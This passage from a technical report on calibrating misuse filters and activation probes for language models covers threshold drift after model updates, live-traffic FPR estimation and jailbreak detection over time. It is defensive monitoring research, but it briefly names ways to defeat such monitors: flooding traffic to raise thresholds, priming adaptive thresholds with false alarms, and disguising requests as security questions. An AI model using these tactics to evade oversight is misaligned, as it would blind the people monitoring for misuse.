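| FPR below target, TPR down, oracle TPR about the same as before | Threshold too high | Reset it on new harmless inputs |
| FPR above target, oracle TPR about the same as before | Threshold too low | Reset it on new harmless inputs |
| FPR above target, oracle TPR down | Harmless inputs now score among the attacks | Reset the threshold to limit false alarms, then retrain with harmless inputs of this kind |
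| FPR on target, TPR and oracle TPR both down | New attacks score lower | Retrain on the new attacks or add a classifier that detects them |
| High AUROC, low oracle TPR | The highest-scoring harmless inputs outscore many attacks | Examine those inputs and each attack family, then retrain |
| ECE or slope worse, oracle TPR unchanged | Scores no longer match probabilities, or prevalence has changed | Refit the calibration map if anyone uses the scores as probabilities |
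| F1 down, FPR and TPR unchanged | Different share of harmful inputs in the test | Compare at equal prevalence |
| Good detection when the tester changes only the harmful inputs | Classifier may be detecting the change itself | Make the same change to harmless inputs and test again |
| TPR steady, harmful answers up | Filter may be stopping mostly attacks that would have failed | Measure TPR on successful attacks and train on outcomes |

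## Frozen thresholds when the monitored model is updated

A probe reads a language model's activations, so an update to the model can change the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold even if the traffic stays the same. A guard model that reads only the prompt avoids this problem because its score doesn't depend on which model will answer the prompt.

### How the false-positive rate can change without the ranking

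In the invented example from the previous section, harmless scores have a mean of 0 and harmful scores have a mean of 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives an FPR of 1%.

Suppose an update raises every score by 0.5. The threshold is now 1.83 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and 3.4% of harmless prompts score above it. If the update also raises the standard deviation of the harmless scores to 1.2, the threshold is only 1.83 / 1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations above the mean, and the FPR rises to 6.4%.

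| Change to every score | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 57% | 0.96 |
| Rises by 0.5 | 3.4% | 75% | 0.96 |
| Stretches by 1.2, then rises by 0.5 | 6.4% | 84% | 0.96 |
| Falls by 0.5 | 0.24% | 37% | 0.96 |

AUROC stays the same because harmful and harmless scores change in the same way, so every pair of inputs keeps its order. In the third row, the frozen threshold flags the same inputs that a threshold of 1.52 would have flagged before the update. Raising the frozen threshold to 1.2 × 2.33 + 0.5, or about 3.3, restores the original FPR and TPR.

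A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, w·x + b. If an update moves the average activation of harmless prompts by a vector d, their average score moves by

w·d = |w| × |d| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the movement and the probe's weights. A large movement at right angles to w leaves the average score unchanged, while a smaller one along w can multiply the false alarms.

### Updates of public models

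Shire and Kim measured this effect on pairs of public models. Each pair consisted of an older and a newer version with the same number of parameters (at most 9 billion). They trained a probe for harmful prompts on the older model and set its threshold to flag 1% of a control sample. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the newer model's activations on the same prompts. They tested 16 pairs, two of them also on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases.

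They trained five versions of each probe and randomly split the harmless prompts 1,000 times into one part for setting the threshold and another for testing it, to average out random variation in the control sample. Their main measure is the FPR after the update divided by the FPR before it. Half of the cases appear below. A *base* model has been trained only to predict text, and an *instruct* model has also been trained to follow instructions.

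| Phase | Update | Test prompts | FPR ratio | TPR before | TPR after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| 1 | Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71.3% | 89.4% | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| 1 | Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
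| 1 | Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | Aegis 2.0 | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| 1 | Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| 2 | OLMo-2-7B, base to first instruct stage | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| 2 | Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| 2 | Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | WildGuardMix | 1.2 | 73.2% | 74.1% | 0.978 | 0.977 |
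| 2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

The FPR at least doubled in eight of the nine cases in the first phase and two of the nine in the second. It fell by more than half in one second-phase case. Four of the ten increases were close enough to twofold that some ways of dividing the prompts gave less than a doubling.

The false-positive rate rose most in the first row, from 1.01% to 15.12%. On a million harmless messages a day, that would mean about 150,000 false flags instead of 10,000. The AUROC in this case fell by 0.0058, and no other case had a larger change.

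The TPR rose in all ten cases where the FPR at least doubled. An evaluation that used only harmful prompts would show detection rising from 39.6% to 79.1% after the first update. Once Shire and Kim reset the threshold to give a 1% FPR on the new model, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, slightly less than before the update.

The last row shows the opposite case. False alarms almost disappeared, but the probe missed almost two-thirds of harmful prompts. AUROC fell by only 0.004, so a developer would not have noticed either kind of failure from it.

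### What these counts can support

The two phases differ in too many ways to tell from their counts which kind of update is more dangerous. Every first-phase pair starts from a base model, and both models receive the raw prompt without chat formatting. Most second-phase pairs start from an instruct model, which receives the prompt in its own chat format. In three second-phase cases, including both large increases, the update changed the chat format as well as the model.

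The part of the prompt that the probe reads also matters. In the second phase, Shire and Kim averaged the activations over the user's message. When they instead used the activations at the last position in the formatted prompt, the FPR doubled in none of the nine cases and fell by more than half in three. They also reselected the probe's layer for this test, so the reading position may not explain the whole difference.

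Shire and Kim registered many predictions in advance by committing them to their own repository, which is weaker evidence of timing than a public registry. Those predictions did not include the counts of doubled and halved rates. They chose the twofold cut-off after seeing the first scores and classified the 18 cases after seeing all of them. They fixed the rule for choosing the second-phase pairs before any of those pairs had an evaluation score, but no written rule survives for the first phase. "Eight out of nine" is therefore good evidence that the problem exists, but a poor estimate of how common it is.

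A looser target reduced the ratios but not always the number of extra false alarms. At a 5% target, the FPR at least doubled in five of the 18 cases, compared with ten at the stricter target. For the Mistral update in the first row, the ratio fell from 17.4 to 5.2, but 5.2 times a 5% rate means the probe flagged roughly a quarter of harmless prompts.

The average FPR can also hide a larger change on hard benign inputs. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's FPR rose by a factor of 1.2 on WildGuardMix and 2.2 on XSTest's safe prompts.

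### Safety training and the direction of the shift

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 themselves to see how the training data affects the threshold. They used *LoRA*, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained one version on Alpaca's general instructions and another on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety examples.

After 25 training steps, the FPR across layers was typically off by a factor of about 1.6 for the Alpaca version and 10 for the safety version. The formula for w·d helps explain the difference. At the probe's chosen layer, Alpaca training moved harmless activations by about 29 standard deviations, but the cosine with the probe's direction was −0.0013, so they moved only about −0.04 along it. Safety training moved them by 51 standard deviations with a cosine of 0.041, so they moved about 2.1 towards the harmful side.

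The registered prediction that safety training would do more damage held after 25, 100 and 400 steps. The prediction that damage would grow with more training did not hold, since both versions had their largest errors at 25 steps. Each version was trained only once, so the results are little evidence of how much the effect varies between runs.

These small cosines also explain why general similarity measures are a poor guide to changes in the FPR. Between the Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 base models, one standard measure of activation similarity was at least 0.993 out of a maximum of 1 at every layer, yet the FPR more than tripled. When the probe was a small neural network instead of a linear one, the FPR still at least doubled in seven of the nine first-phase cases.

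### Studies that judge old probes by AUROC

Other researchers have tested whether probes survive updates, but mostly by measuring AUROC. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes conversations, personal information and requests the model should refuse. After excluding combinations with no public model, Duan had 2,520 cases across twelve kinds of update, six layers and five probe seeds.

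Duan counts a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop, and a final AUROC below 0.70 as an operational failure. The results depended strongly on the type of update. *Quantization*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run, caused a big drop in 1.9% of 840 cases and no operational failures. LoRA fine-tuning caused a big drop in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning on top of a quantized model did so in 54%. About 14% of the fine-tuned cases were operational failures.

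Big drops were also more common for some tasks than others, occurring in 57% of cases for personal-information probes and 8% for refusal probes. Some of the updates trained the models specifically to handle private or unsafe text, but retraining a behaviour did not always damage its probe, as the refusal probes stayed fairly stable after safety training.

None of Shire and Kim's 18 cases needs attention by Duan's criteria, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The AUROC limit of 0.70 is also lenient for a strict FPR target. If benign and harmful scores are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.70 gives a TPR of only about 6% at a 1% FPR.

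For Duan's high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but the median TPR at a 1% FPR fell by about 12 points. The thresholds appear to have been reset for each updated model. If so, the TPR fell because the probes ranked prompts less accurately, and a frozen threshold could add further error. The TPR estimates are imprecise because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% FPR allows only one or two false positives.

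The two studies differ on how much fine-tuning harms ranking. Duan's median change in AUROC after LoRA was −0.037, while in Shire and Kim's LoRA runs it was about −0.009. They used different models, tasks and training data, and Shire and Kim say they cannot explain the difference. A developer should therefore check both the ranking and the threshold after fine-tuning.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) also found that fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests hurt standard probes much more than quantization did. Its alternative is a probe that represents each prompt by its distance from a fixed set of reference prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, this kept the average fall in AUROC between 0.1 and 1.2 points. Such a probe is easier to reuse, but the developer still needs to measure its FPR at the old threshold.

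The conclusion of *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) has the same gap. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them to later versions, including models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. Tsatsos concludes that developers can reuse the probes. The stable AUROC supports reusing their weights, but it doesn't show whether their thresholds can be kept. At a default threshold, which did not target any particular FPR, the probes flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts.

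### Explaining the change with two numbers

Shire and Kim tested whether the mean and standard deviation of harmless scores are enough to explain the new FPR, as they are in the invented example. Their *two-moment model* takes each harmless prompt's old score s and predicts its new score:

predicted score = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. The modelled FPR is the share of predicted scores at or above the old threshold. If μ₀ is 0, σ₀ is 1, μ₁ is 0.5 and σ₁ is 1.2, an old score of 1.6 becomes 2.42 and crosses a threshold of 2.33. This rescaling keeps the original shape of the distribution, including any long tail.

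They registered three predictions about the model for the second phase, and all three held. In 57 of the 63 combinations of update and layer, the modelled change in FPR was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change. A simpler version that moves the mean but does not change the spread was that close in 46.

Those totals overstate how well the models do, because in most of the 63 combinations the FPR hardly changed. In the 22 where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was close in 17 and the simpler one in nine. The change in spread therefore matters a lot when the FPR changes. The model calculates the FPR for a set of prompts from the new scores of those same prompts, so these results test whether it can explain a change in FPR, not whether it can forecast one.

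### Estimating the new rate without new labels

To make a practical check, Shire and Kim calculate the two means and standard deviations from the control sample alone. They then treat the scores as normally distributed and estimate how much the FPR has changed:

estimated ratio = P(Z > (T − μ₁)/σ₁) / P(Z > (T − μ₀)/σ₀)

Z is a standard normal variable and T is the frozen threshold. The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the invented example, the ratio would be about 6.4. The developer needs no new labels because the stored prompts are already known to be harmless.

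Real scores are not exactly normal, but taking a ratio cancels part of the error. If the normal formula gives half the true FPR both before and after an update, the estimated ratio is still correct.

Shire and Kim compared this estimate with other checks on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase. The AUROC rule uses Duan's two criteria: a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 or a final AUROC below 0.70. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between the old and new score distributions.

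| Check | Flags when the FPR has doubled or halved | False alarms when it has not |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated ratio | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 45.7% |
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 0% |

The AUROC rule missed almost every damaging update. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught the most, but it also reacted to score changes far from the threshold. The combinations include many layers of the same few models, so they are not independent. Shire and Kim give no confidence intervals for these percentages.

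Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the estimate and requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so it is the better default when the control sample is large. The estimate is more useful for small samples because it uses every score. With 200 prompts, it separated damaging from harmless updates better than the count did, as Shire and Kim had predicted.

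When Shire and Kim artificially shifted all the scores up or down by fixed amounts, the estimate based on the normal approximation flagged 95% of the large changes in FPR, but also 43% of the other cases. Most of those score distributions had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, though their fuller explanation based on heavy tails failed one of its tests.

### Resetting the threshold on stored prompts

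If the FPR has changed, the developer can score the stored harmless prompts with the updated model and set a new threshold from those scores. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in each of the nine first-phase cases. The target was 1%, and the average FPR returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%. Fresh harmless prompts from the same population gave similar results.

The Mistral base-to-instruct update lowered the TPR at a 1% FPR on both datasets, by about 4 points on Aegis and 9 on WildGuardMix. In the other seven cases, the TPR stayed close to its old value or rose.

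The new threshold is subject to sampling error, like any other. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on a few examples, reset a probe's threshold on 100 harmless prompts to target a 5% FPR. The FPR on other harmless prompts ranged from 4% to 9%, which is unsurprising with such a small control sample.

To reset the threshold, the developer must have kept the prompts themselves, because their old scores can't be used for the new model. The stored prompts must be intact and still represent the harmless traffic to which the target applies. Public prompts carry a further risk, because the new model may have been trained on them and respond to them differently. Shire and Kim found 763 of their own dataset items in the conversations used for another safety fine-tune, though that version still showed more damage than the Alpaca version after they removed a wider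 set of matching items.

Another possible repair changes the activations instead of the threshold. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70.

Shire and Kim found that this kind of repair often leaves the FPR wrong. They tried two maps on 27 sets of models, made up of the nine first-phase cases, the nine second-phase pairs and nine of their own fine-tunes. With a map fitted by regularised linear regression, the FPR at the old threshold was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27. A map that only shifts and rotates the activations failed in 13. The developer therefore has to measure the FPR again after realigning the activations, and may still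 have to reset the threshold.

Developers of ordinary classifiers face a similar problem each time they retrain, because the new version may give the same input a different score. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes translating each release's raw scores onto a fixed scale of false-positive rates. A translated score of 0.3 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1%, and 0.5 to a rate of 0.1%. The raw threshold changes with each release, but a customer who blocks everything above 0.5 can keep the same setting.

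Berlin fitted the scale on 59,706 legitimate credit-card transactions and tested it on another 139,315. The FPR was 1.02% for a target of 1% and 0.1005% for a target of 0.1%. These results support the scale's accuracy on fresh data, but the test covered only one version of one fraud detector, so it did not measure stability across releases. In principle the same method would work for a probe, provided the developer refits the scale whenever the probe or the monitored model changes.

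## Measuring and resetting the false-positive rate on live traffic

After a model update, a developer can reset the threshold using stored prompts known to be harmless. When the traffic changes, those prompts may no longer represent it, and the new traffic has no labels. The developer can then directly observe only the *flag rate*, the share of all inputs, harmful and harmless, that the classifier flags.

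### From the flag rate to the false-positive rate

Among flagged inputs, a share of 1 − precision is harmless. Multiplying this by the flag rate gives false flags as a share of all traffic, and dividing by the harmless share of traffic gives the FPR:

FPR = flag rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − prevalence)

Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of a million exchanges, 0.1% of the exchanges are harmful, and the classifier catches 80% of those. Then 800 of the 1,000 flags are correct and 200 are false, so the false-positive rate is 200 / 999,000, or about 0.02%. If a developer had set the threshold to flag 0.1% of live traffic, assuming almost all of it was harmless, the false-positive rate would be about a fifth of the intended 0.1%.

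The next table keeps the flag rate at 0.1% and the TPR at 80%.

| Prevalence | Precision | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.8% | 0.099% |
| 0.01% | 8% | 0.092% |
| 0.05% | 40% | 0.060% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.020% |

The flag rate is a good substitute for the FPR when the misuse a classifier targets is very rare, but not when it is common. If misuse makes up more than 0.125% of traffic, a classifier that flags 0.1% of traffic cannot catch 80% of the misuse, even if every flag is correct.

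A change in the flag rate is also ambiguous. If it doubles, the cause could be a wave of attacks or a benign shift.

Shire and Kim used 1,000 unlabelled prompts to reset the threshold after a model update so that it flagged the same share of prompts as before. This worked while the share of harmful prompts stayed at 1%, with an FPR between 0.98 and 1.09 times the target. When 5% of the prompts after the update were harmful, the FPR fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times the target. The probes then caught only 21–32% of harmful prompts, compared with 35–72% when they reset the threshold on prompts known to be harmless. An attacker could cause the same failure by sending many high-scoring prompts. When such prompts made up 2% of the traffic sample, the probes caught less than 2% of harmful prompts at the new threshold.

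Holding the number of flags constant makes more sense when reviewers' time is the limit. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) simulates a system that sends analysts the 400 or so files a month with the lowest classifier confidence. Each month, the system resets its threshold using unlabelled scores from the previous six months. The number of files arriving fell from 5,600 to 1,700 a month, so a frozen threshold sent analysts steadily fewer files. The rolling threshold cut the typical monthly error in the number sent from 257 files to 148. This makes the workload steadier but does not control the share of harmless files that analysts receive.

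### Reviewing a sample of flags

Reviewers estimate precision by reading a random sample of flagged inputs and deciding which are harmless. The prevalence of harmful traffic is still unknown, but if it is below 1%, leaving it out of the formula changes the estimated FPR by less than 1% of its value.

Let q be the share of flags that are harmless. To estimate the FPR to within a fraction r of its value, with 95% confidence, the developer needs about this many reviews:

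m = (1.96 / r)² × (1 − q) / q

| Precision | Reviews for an FPR within 20% | Reviews for an FPR within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 96 |
| 50% | 96 | 384 |
| 80% | 384 | 1,537 |
| 95% | 1,825 | 7,299 |

The estimate takes more reviews when precision is higher, because fewer of the reviewed flags are false. At five minutes a review, 384 reviews take about 32 hours. The formula doesn't work if reviewers find no false flags, but they can still estimate an upper limit on the share of false flags. If 300 randomly chosen flags are all correct, that share is probably below 1%.

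Reviewers' mistakes matter most when precision is high. Suppose 95% of flags are correct and reviewers wrongly mark 5% of those correct flags as harmless. They will report that 9.75% of all flags are false when the true share is 5%, which nearly doubles the estimated FPR. At a precision of 20%, the same error rate would raise the reported share only from 80% to 81%.

The sample also has to be random. User appeals are a poor substitute, because many people with harmless questions rephrase them instead of appealing, and some people with harmful questions appeal.

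Reviewers can estimate the FPR at the current threshold or any higher one from flagged inputs alone. To estimate it at a lower threshold, they must also read some inputs that the classifier let through. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) uses this kind of sampling for systems that detect unusual inputs. Experts check everything the system flags as unusual, plus a small random share of what it accepts as normal. If they check 2% of accepted inputs, each error they find there counts as 50 in the estimate. The paper uses "false positive" for an unusual input that the system accepts, which would be a miss in a misuse filter. The same sampling method can also estimate false alarms.

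Measuring misses takes much more review. In the example with a prevalence of 0.1%, the classifier misses 200 of the million exchanges, so a reviewer would have to read about 5,000 unflagged exchanges to find one miss. A random audit can therefore track the FPR of a live filter with fairly little review, but the developer will usually have to estimate the TPR from test attacks.

A 95% interval is valid for one check, so a developer who checks every week will eventually see a false warning. *ASAT* (2025) uses confidence limits that hold at all times simultaneously, even while the system changes its scores and thresholds. It assumes that the experts never make mistakes and that the data do not shift. If the data may shift, it suggests detecting the shift and starting again.

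### A fresh control sample

The most direct fix is to draw a new control sample from recent traffic. The developer scores the sample, has reviewers remove harmful items from the highest-scoring part, and applies the order-statistic rule as before.

The difficulty is getting enough data while it is still recent. Berlin gives a planning rule for the number of harmless inputs needed to measure an FPR of p to within a fraction r:

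n ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

For a 0.1% target, this gives 16,000 inputs for an error of 50%, 64,000 for 25% and 400,000 for 10%. A service with 20,000 exchanges a day can collect 64,000 inputs in just over three days, but one with 1,000 a day needs two months, and the traffic may have changed again by then.

Suppose a service with a 0.1% FPR target gets 10,000 harmless inputs a week, and its FPR at any given threshold rises by 5% of its value every week. Estimating the FPR from one week of data gives a relative error of about 32%, almost all from the small sample. Twelve weeks of data gives about the same error, because the average input is six weeks old. The best window, about four weeks, still gives an error of about 19%. A small service therefore can't hold a 0.1% FPR precisely while its traffic keeps changing, however carefully it chooses the window.

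Some developers instead correct the individual false alarms that users report. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) does this for malware detectors by adjusting a customer's copy of the model until it accepts the wrongly flagged file. This adjustment also changes the scores of other files, which changes the FPR. The paper therefore suggests sending the corrected model back to the vendor, which has the data to set a new threshold.

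### Reweighting the old control sample

If only the mix of harmless traffic has changed, the developer can keep the old control sample and give more weight to the kinds of input that have become more common. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes how to weight each input by its *density ratio*, which is the frequency of such inputs in the new harmless traffic divided by their frequency in the old.

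1. Collect recent traffic, without labels, and estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to tell recent inputs from old ones and use the odds it gives.
2. Add up the weights of all control inputs and of the new input that needs a decision. Call the total W.
3. Find the lowest control score for which the weights of all control inputs above it, plus the weight of the new input, come to at most α × W.
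4. Flag the new input if its score is above this threshold.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that equal weights give the ordinary order-statistic rule. The threshold rises if difficult inputs have become more common and falls if they have become rarer.

In the earlier example, hard inputs grew from 2% to 6% of harmless traffic, so each hard control input has a weight of 3 and each ordinary one has a weight of 0.96. With 10,000 control inputs and a 0.1% target, the weights of the control inputs that score above the threshold can total about nine when the new input is ordinary and seven when it is hard. Two hard control inputs above the threshold already total six, which is most of either limit.

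A common measure of lost precision is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 9,200 out of 10,000, which understates the loss because the threshold depends only on the highest scores. If scores follow the normal distributions assumed in that example, only about five control inputs lie above the new threshold, and the hard ones carry four-fifths of the weight. The relative error in the FPR is about 51%, compared with 32% for a fresh sample of the same size. For setting this threshold, the 10,000 old inputs give only as much precision as about 3,800 fresh ones.

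Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, with a target error rate of 10%. When they changed the mix of test data, the ordinary method's error rate rose to 17.8%. The weighted method's error rate was 9.2%, though it varied more from trial to trial. They could use the exact weights because they had created the shift themselves, but a developer has to estimate them.

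The estimate can be wrong if misuse has also become more common in recent traffic, because reweighting then gives too much weight to harmless control inputs that resemble harmful ones. The threshold ends up too high as a result. Reweighting also can't account for inputs of a kind missing from the control sample, such as messages in a newly supported language.

Very rare groups cause similar problems. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group has a density ratio of about 21 and everything else has a ratio of about 0.99, which corresponds to the group growing from about 0.05% of inputs to 1%. In this case, older error bounds are calculated as if the whole control sample were 21 times smaller. That is too pessimistic for many purposes but may be justified for a strict filter. A control sample of 10,000 would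 contain about five inputs from that group, and if the group tends to score high, those five could determine the threshold.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

A developer who knows which group each input belongs to, such as its language or product, can set a threshold for each group from that group's own control sample. If every group has an FPR of 0.1%, the overall FPR stays at 0.1% however the mix of groups changes, and small groups are protected from a higher FPR that the overall rate would hide.

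Each group needs a full-sized control sample. By Berlin's rule, measuring a 0.1% FPR to within 25% takes 64,000 harmless inputs per language, or 1.28 million for 20 languages.

Detection also becomes uneven. Suppose the developer in the same example can recognise security-related inputs and gives them their own threshold. To lower the FPR on harmless security questions from 2.55% to 0.1%, the developer has to raise that threshold so far that the classifier catches only 38% of harmful inputs in that group, compared with 85% elsewhere. An attacker would then evade detection more often by making a request look like a security question.

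The developer could instead use a single threshold that keeps the FPR of every group below a limit. This threshold is the highest of the group thresholds, so it depends partly on chance. If ten groups have identical score distributions and each has 1,000 control inputs, the highest of ten thresholds, each set for a 1% FPR, gives an actual FPR of only about 0.6% on average. The classifier then misses some harmful inputs because one group's control sample happened to contain unusually high scores.

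### Adjusting the threshold over time

Another approach is to correct the threshold a little after every decision. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed this method for forecasts that give a range of values. Applied to a filter, it keeps a nominal rate a_t and uses it to set the threshold for the next input. After each harmless input, it updates the rate:

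a_(t+1) = a_t + γ × (α − e_t)

Here e_t is 1 if the classifier flagged the harmless input and 0 if not, and γ is the step size. A false alarm lowers the nominal rate, which raises the threshold. Each harmless input that passes raises the nominal rate slightly.

With this rule, the average false-positive rate approaches α over time however the traffic changes, even if the data are not exchangeable. But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that this guarantee is weaker because it covers only the average over the whole stream. A filter that flagged no harmless inputs for 99 days and all of them on the hundredth would average 1% if traffic were steady.

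Gibbs and Candès used a target error rate of 10% and a step size of 0.005 to forecast how much stock prices would vary. The adaptive method stayed close to its target on all 12 stocks, while a fixed method clearly failed on some, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They averaged the error rates over two years of trading, so a failure lasting a few weeks could go unnoticed.

The same step size would be far too large for a strict filter. At a 0.1% target, one false alarm would lower the nominal rate from 0.1% to about −0.4%. A negative rate means an infinite threshold, so the filter would flag nothing until about 800 more harmless inputs had passed. A step size of 0.0001 avoids this but adapts slowly. The average FPR is guaranteed to be within 0.1 percentage points of the target only after about ten million harmless inputs, compared with 200,000 for the larger step.

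The method also requires feedback on which messages were harmless, and the developer only gets this if someone reads them. When harm is rare, reviewing every flagged message is enough, since only those can be false alarms, as long as the developer counts every unflagged message as harmless. If reviews take a day, the threshold is always a day out of date. An attacker could also send harmless messages that look harmful, wait for the false alarms to raise the threshold, and then send the harmful request.

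### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* shows how detection changes over a longer period, from February to December 2023. Its data include 19,650 harmless WildChat prompts with their original dates. It also has about 3,900 jailbreaks, most of which combine a reusable template with a harmful request. To imitate how jailbreaks spread, the team drew ten a day from the website JailbreakChat, favouring templates that were popular or gaining votes.

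The team first cleaned the harmless data. Reviewers read 1,200 WildChat prompts that had led a model to produce toxic output and found 54 jailbreaks. If these had stayed in the sample as harmless examples, they would have made up about 0.27% of it, and a detector limited to a false-positive rate of 0.1% could have caught no more than about 36% of similar jailbreaks.

A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, with its threshold unchanged. The team compared it with detectors retrained every week on either human labels or the detector's own labels from the week before.

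| Detector | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as human ones only when it had a good start and was retrained often. With one initial week of human labels, the self-labelling detector caught 97.3% at an FPR of 0.3% if it was retrained weekly and 95.6% if monthly. A detector that was never retrained caught 95.5%, and one given human labels every week caught 99.8%.

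The task is also fairly easy because the jailbreaks from the website came from only 76 templates, so a detector that has learned a template one week can recognise it the next. The team tested the self-labelling detector on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were missing from the data, and it caught only 10% and 14% of the successful ones.

The paper reports TPR at fixed FPRs but does not describe a separate control sample, so the thresholds were probably oracle thresholds. The results therefore don't show what FPR a developer would have gotten by setting each week's threshold in advance.

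### Keeping the rate stable across releases

A developer who retrains weekly also has to reset the threshold weekly, but can spare customers the change by converting raw scores to Berlin's fixed scale of false-positive rates (FPRs). For each release, the developer scores a sample of n harmless inputs, sorts the scores, and assigns the k-th highest an FPR of roughly k/n. The developer then fits a smooth rising curve through these points to convert any raw score to a position on the scale. The same curve can be used for several purposes, such as blocking at 0.1%, alerting at 1% and sending inputs for further checks at 10%.

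Berlin prefers to hold the FPR stable rather than precision because the FPR's denominator is the large number of harmless inputs. Precision depends on the much smaller number of flagged inputs and on attacks that are hard to collect. FPR estimates are still uncertain at the strictest settings. At a target of 0.01%, the fraud detector wrongly flagged 13 of 139,315 legitimate transactions, or 0.0093%, with a 95% interval of 0.0050% to 0.0160%.

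The method assumes that attacks change quickly while harmless traffic stays fairly stable. Berlin acknowledges that if users' behaviour changes, the FPR at every setting will change too. The developer then has to refit the scale on fresh harmless inputs, even without a new release.

### What a reset costs

In the earlier example of a benign shift, restoring the FPR to 0.1% lowered detection from 80% to 72%. On a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, keeping the old threshold catches eight more harmful exchanges but also produces about 1,000 more false flags.

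One way to choose is to put a cost on each kind of error and minimise the total:

cost = C_false × (1 − π) × FPR + C_miss × π × (1 − TPR)

π is prevalence, and C_false and C_miss are the costs of a false flag and a miss. At the best threshold, catching one more harmful input would add C_miss / C_false false flags. Before the shift, lowering the threshold slightly would have added about 105 false flags for each extra catch. If that threshold was the best choice, a miss must be about 105 times as bad as a false flag. The next table uses this ratio to compare the options after the shift, with costs measured in false flags.

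| Choice after the shift | FPR | False flags a day | Caught out of 100 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | 0.20% | 2,000 | 80 | 4,100 |
| Minimise the cost | 0.12% | 1,230 | 74 | 3,910 |
| Restore the FPR | 0.10% | 1,000 | 72 | 3,940 |

Restoring the FPR is nearly as good as minimising the loss here, and keeping the old threshold is the worst choice. A different loss per missed harmful item could reverse this order.

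### A fixed rate or a weighted cost

The main argument for fixing the FPR is that a developer can do it with harmless inputs alone. The developer doesn't have to estimate the prevalence of harmful content, collect future attacks or decide how harmful a miss would be. Reviewers get a predictable amount of work, and the developer can tell users how often to expect a false alarm.

However, a fixed rate still implicitly weights misses against false flags. In the example, holding the FPR at 0.1% meant accepting about 105 false flags for one more catch before the shift, but only about 82 after it. The developer has in effect decided that misses matter less than before, although nothing about the harm has changed.

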